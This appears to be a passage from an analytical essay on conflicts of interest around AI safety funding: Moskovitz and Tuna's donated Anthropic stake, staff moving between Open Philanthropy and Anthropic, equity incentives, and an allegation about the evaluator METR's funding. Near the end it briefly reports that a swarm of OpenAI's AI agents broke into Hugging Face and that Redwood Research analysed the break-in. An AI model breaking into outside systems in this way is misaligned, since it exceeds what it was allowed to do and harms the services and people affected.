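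In another way, the move simplified things, because nobody is likely to mistake an Anthropic employee for an independent analyst. But much more money is now at stake. When Mathews and Goldman reported the hire, Anthropic was worth $60 billion, less than a twentieth of its value after the stock market listing.

He also seems to have given up his last formal role at Open Philanthropy. LittleSis, a website that tracks connections between powerful people and organizations, quoted a description of Open Philanthropy's governance in 2024 that listed him on the board of its research nonprofit. By May 2025, Open Philanthropy's lists of its two boards, one for the nonprofit and one for the company that employs its grantmakers, did not include him. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* did not list him in April 2026 either. The encyclopedia entry that still showed him as a director in March 2026 was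 therefore out of date.

He must have left the board between the end of April 2024 and May 2025. He started at Anthropic in January 2025, so he may have been both an Anthropic employee and an Open Philanthropy board member for a few months, or the two roles may not have overlapped.

### Muehlhauser's resignation from Anthropic's board

Luke Muehlhauser faced a similar choice the same spring but chose the opposite, giving up his Anthropic board seat to keep his job at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic said only that he wanted to focus on Open Philanthropy. According to Mowshowitz, Muehlhauser said the seat conflicted with his work there and with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

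Mowshowitz did not see a conflict. He wrote that if a director of Anthropic could not also argue for strong regulation, something might be very wrong at Anthropic. He suspected there was more to the story, and thought Muehlhauser had plausibly kept the wrong job, since the board seat was more important. A commenter agreed and added that Open Philanthropy could easily have found somebody with similar beliefs to replace him.

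Mowshowitz is right that the two roles need not clash as badly as they would at an ordinary company, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its directors must weigh the public good. But they must also weigh the shareholders' interests, and a lawmaker would have good reason to be wary of advice on AI regulation from a director of an AI company. Muehlhauser's explanation makes sense even if Anthropic didn't object to anything he advocated.

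The same commenter suspected the conflict was small in practice, because Open Philanthropy funded little applied policy work, and most of what it did fund was work Anthropic supported anyway, such as research on testing AI models. This makes the resignation look less necessary, but it does little to reassure a critic who thinks the funder and the lab agreed so often because they were so close.

Muehlhauser may not have given up much by resigning. Another commenter noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to take control of his seat that July, about two months after Anthropic announced his departure. The trustees could have kept him on, but he had no guarantee that they would.

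### Carlsmith and the argument over equity

Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 raised a different problem, because a funder's staff may go easier on a company that might one day hire them. Open Philanthropy's disclosure lists mention former employers by name, but possible future ones fall only under a general heading for "any other interests". Carlsmith led research and was not mainly a grantmaker, so he could influence where the money went but had less direct power to favor a future employer.

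Carlsmith explained his decision in a long post. He showed it to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it, but said that he spoke only for himself. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needed the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, but could otherwise write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he wasn't speaking for the company. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. His willingness to say this suggests that he wasn't trying to protect the value of Anthropic's shares, though he wrote the post before he started working there.

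Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, but admitted that the equity might still distort his incentives. A commenter on LessWrong asked why he would take equity at all, arguing that someone who would help shape Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would largely remove it. But he wrote that the sum was large enough that "I don't turn it down casually". He wanted some of the money for donations, and some for his family, his security and the freedom to fund his own projects. He would accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He was also unsure what the general rule for safety staff should be. A company could pay them the same amount in cash instead. But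 if it did not, safety staff who felt obliged to refuse equity would earn much less than colleagues who made the models more powerful, and good researchers might then avoid safety work.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said the value of the equity had almost no effect on their decisions, and they couldn't recall ever thinking about it when arguing for something commercially costly. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee conceded that this was a risk and said friends, status and the wish to belong were much stronger sources of bias. That may be true, but it is far easier for an employee to refuse equity than to give up their friends.

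Some employees have pledged part of their equity to charity. According to one participant, Anthropic matches these gifts three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. A pledge stops employees from spending that money on themselves, but they still have a reason to want a higher share price, because the charities they care about would receive more.

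The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Carlsmith and Karnofsky have both admitted that they do stand to gain from a higher valuation. But Coxon could make his statement only by leaving the company, which meant giving up whatever influence he had inside it.

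## The Anthropic stake and the choice of what to fund

Moskovitz and Tuna had far more money at stake in Anthropic than Coxon did. In early 2025, almost two years before Anthropic's shares began trading, they gave their stake to a nonprofit.

### What the couple gave up

The New York Times report that Jacobine quotes calls this an unusual move. Levine, the couple's spokesman, told the newspaper they did it to avoid personally profiting from selling the stock. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake at $500 million and wrote that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns.

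If the stake was worth $500 million when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, the couple owned roughly 0.8 percent of the company. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a value of $1.5 trillion at listing, which would make the same fraction worth about $12.5 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic has issued new shares since the $60 billion valuation, but the couple clearly gave up billions of dollars. That is better evidence of their motives than anything they have said. Still, they had already committed to giving away most of their wealth, so the transfer was probably a smaller sacrifice for them than it would have been for an ordinary investor.

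When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Moskovitz told the Times that "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He thought AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He said this more than five years after investing, so it is weak evidence of what he intended in 2021, but stronger evidence that owning the shares did not stop him from criticizing the company. A slower Anthropic would presumably be worth less.

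He did not ask Anthropic to slow down unilaterally, so he and Karnofsky could still agree about pauses. He also did not mention the timing of the stock market listing, so his statement does not support the claim that he tried to delay it. However, the money Anthropic raised will presumably help the company move faster.

### Why the nonprofit may still want Anthropic to do well

Suppose, hypothetically, that the nonprofit holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares and gives away 10 percent of its assets each year. If the share price halves, Moskovitz and Tuna lose nothing personally, but the nonprofit loses $2.5 billion and its yearly giving falls from $500 million to $250 million. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion in 2025, so the $250 million cut would equal about a quarter of its grants for that year. People who care about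 those grants would want the share price to recover, and the equity that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity creates the same incentive.

This conflict would mostly disappear if the nonprofit had sold its shares and bought a broad mix of investments, or if it funded nothing related to AI. It would be serious if the nonprofit held little else and funded much of the work of checking on Anthropic. Outsiders also don't know who decides when to sell the shares or how to vote them. Levine may have had a good reason for declining to name the nonprofit, but his refusal makes the couple's best evidence much harder to check.

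The couple's giving is growing. Eleven days after Anthropic listed, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, bringing their total for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explained that they expected considerably more money from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years. The announcement does not mention Anthropic, and Moskovitz also has wealth from Facebook and Asana, so the Anthropic shares may not be the reason for the increase. If they are, much of the money will buy things like bed nets and vaccines. A malaria charity may depend on Anthropic's share price as much as an AI safety group does, but nobody relies on the charity to judge whether Claude is safe.

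Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, sees an advantage in tying a safety budget to the value of AI companies. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he thinks Moskovitz has in practice done something similar. Tallinn argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal to invest would not have stopped them, and that he can give away more when he is richer. He also thinks his donations matter more if AI progresses quickly, which is when AI shares are likely to do well, so the shares work like insurance.

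Tallinn admitted, though, that shares he could not easily sell were a big constraint on his giving. If AI had advanced very fast while Anthropic was still private, the insurance might have paid out too late to be useful. Anthropic's listing has made this less of a problem.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger, and he worried about becoming biased in its favor. Tallinn agreed that this was fair criticism and said the risk of signaling approval had made him hesitate too. But when he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest, he did not find it obviously better.

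Tallinn's defense partly conflicts with the one Moskovitz gave the Times. If Anthropic could easily have found the money elsewhere, Moskovitz's investment probably did little to speed up AI, but the money itself can't have done much to promote safety either. Any safety benefit would have to come from what he did with his access to the company, for example as a board observer, or from how he and Tuna use the proceeds. He has not said publicly what he achieved as an observer.

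### Kevin Bass's allegation about AI evaluators

Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), made a much more serious charge in September. He alleged that the Anthropic shares went to the Good Ventures Foundation, where their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that they now made up most of its investments. He also alleged that METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, depends on this money. He concluded that METR could not risk saying anything that would hurt Anthropic, and called on Congress to investigate.

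The foundation is a natural guess, since the couple give most of their money through it. But ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarizes its tax filings only through June 2024, before the transfer, and does not list individual shares. It shows total assets of $7.94 billion. If the foundation still had that much and then added $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, the shares would make up 49 percent of its assets, which is close to Bass's claim but not quite a majority.

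Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile on a fundraising website, covers a later filing. It labels the latest grants 2026, but they appear to be from the year that ended in June 2025. They include payments of $3,038,300 and $1,520,150 to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the same amounts as received in May 2025. The filing should therefore cover the months in which the couple gave away their shares. The profile does not show what the foundation owned, but American private foundations have to list their investments in their full tax returns, so the full return for that year is the best place to test Bass's claim about who received the shares.

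Kindora's partial list of grants omits METR but includes $2.3 million for Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models for security risks, so the foundation has funded at least one evaluator. METR's absence is only weak evidence that it received nothing, because Coefficient Giving's donors pay through several organizations. In 2025, MATS received about $4.6 million from the Good Ventures Foundation and about $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving through two other nonprofits, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage charitable funds for many donors. The Anthropic shares could be in a fund of this kind or somewhere else.

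One of METR's known grants came from Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from him in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This supports a milder version of Bass's worry, though not his story about Good Ventures, because even an evaluator that avoided Moskovitz's money could end up relying on someone who gains when Anthropic does well. Karnofsky used to advise METR without pay but is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's page about him.

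Bass goes well beyond this evidence when he writes that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll". Even if the foundation owned the shares and funded METR, METR would be taking money from a shareholder, not from the company. That might give METR an incentive to be lenient, but to show that it had been lenient, Bass would need evidence such as a softened test result or a pattern of treating Anthropic's models more gently than OpenAI's. His claims that the foundation holds the shares and that METR depends on them are allegations, and even if they are true, it does not follow that METR's judgments cannot be trusted.

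The general concern is still reasonable. A funder could influence evaluators without asking for kinder reports, by continuing to renew grants to groups whose work suits it. After a few years, the groups with the harshest conclusions would be smaller than the rest. Evaluators could address much of this concern by publishing the names of their donors, as MATS does, and by asking donors to disclose any large holdings in the companies the evaluators test. Multi-year grants would also help, because an evaluator could publish an unwelcome result without worrying about next year's budget.

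### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In 2024, Good Ventures used its control over the money to stop funding a handful of small areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants. It also decided that, by default, it would not enter new areas in the near term. Neither decision was made to protect an AI lab. Berger apologized to the grantees for the surprise. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in funding research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Other areas it left reportedly included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

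This episode shows the limits of the couple's trust in their expert staff. In his comments on the EA Forum, Moskovitz wrote that he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much", and that he did "want agency over our grants". Many readers thought he was worried about his reputation. He replied that money was not his only constraint, because each controversial grant also took his time and energy and caused him stress. One example was insect welfare work, which he was not yet convinced was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He also hated discovering that he had paid for an event or website that gave a platform to somebody he loathed.

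That is a reasonable thing for a donor to want, and it would be odd to insist that he pay for work he does not believe in. But grantees had few other places to go. Moskovitz recognized this and said he hoped that more donors would make Open Philanthropy's governance independent of him. He thought his power came from the lack of other funders rather than from formal control. He wrote that he would even be happy to leave the board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less.

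He was probably right about the source of his power, so leaving the board, as he offered to do, would have changed little. Grantees would have relied on his money just as much. New donors matter more, but in 2025 they supplied only about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed. Berger had warned in 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

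Moskovitz had also considered funding an independent group that would choose its own grants. In a comment that now appears without a name but is evidently his, he explained that his colleagues had convinced him that critics would still hold him responsible. He came to agree with them. By his own standard, then, he and Tuna remain partly responsible for what the nonprofit does with the Anthropic shares, even if neither of them makes the decisions.

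### Whether his preferences discourage criticism of labs

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thinks the donors' preferences did much more damage than the 5 percent figure suggests. On a podcast summarized in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka said that even a good project could be funded only if it obviously posed little risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions.

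Open Philanthropy turned down an invitation to record its own episode and sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Moskovitz had addressed a similar complaint from Habryka the year before. He disputed that reputation was his main concern, but accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said this was not his aim and that he would try to reduce it. Habryka is not a neutral witness, since Open Philanthropy had cut some of Lightcone's funding, but Moskovitz's concession makes the central part of the charge fairly credible. Grantees who are unsure what a donor dislikes will tend to avoid anything the donor might object to.

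It is much less clear that this affects criticism of AI labs. Moskovitz's stated objections concerned unusual causes, his limited attention and the people some grantees associated with, not OpenAI or Anthropic. A grantee guessing his views from his public statements would probably conclude that he would welcome more criticism of the labs, at least by late 2026. But LessWrong hosts much of the harshest criticism of Anthropic, so withdrawing money from the community around it could weaken that criticism even if Moskovitz never intended to.

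Moskovitz also told forum users that he would explain less about particular decisions, because people treated each new detail as something else to attack. His reluctance is understandable after long arguments with strangers, but it leaves grantees guessing about his views, and that uncertainty is how the chilling effect works. He could easily help by stating plainly that criticism of Anthropic would never count against a grantee.

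### Berger's answer and the example of Redwood Research

Berger has addressed the question of independence more directly. When an interviewer suggested that people see Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation", he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he did not think his organization had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as other players did. He noted that Coefficient Giving shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues. He also thinks charities have a natural role in building safeguards for AI, because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves.

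Berger's best example is Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that his organization helped to start. Coefficient Giving gave it a $36 million grant in November 2025. The following July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the break-in. Berger said that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He added that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that regulators might later hire people charities had trained.

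The case supports Berger's claim that donors can pay for useful expertise before governments do. It is a poor test of whether Coefficient Giving's grantees can be tough on Anthropic, because the company under investigation was Anthropic's main rival. Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation had no stake in OpenAI as of 2025. OpenAI also chose Redwood as its investigator, and a lab is unlikely to choose one it expects to be unfair. A harder test would be whether a group that Coefficient Giving funds would publish a critical report after an incident at Anthropic.

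*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) drew a gloomier lesson from Redwood, arguing that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price, and many employees will also have large sums to donate. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money.

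These donors could make Coefficient Giving independent of Moskovitz, as he said he wanted. But if most of them work at Anthropic, the organization would come to rely on the people who set the company's pace instead of on Moskovitz, who has criticized it. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much money would come, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Some of them may well want to fund Anthropic's critics, and Coefficient Giving is less likely to offend several thousand people at once than a single couple. Many of the employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.
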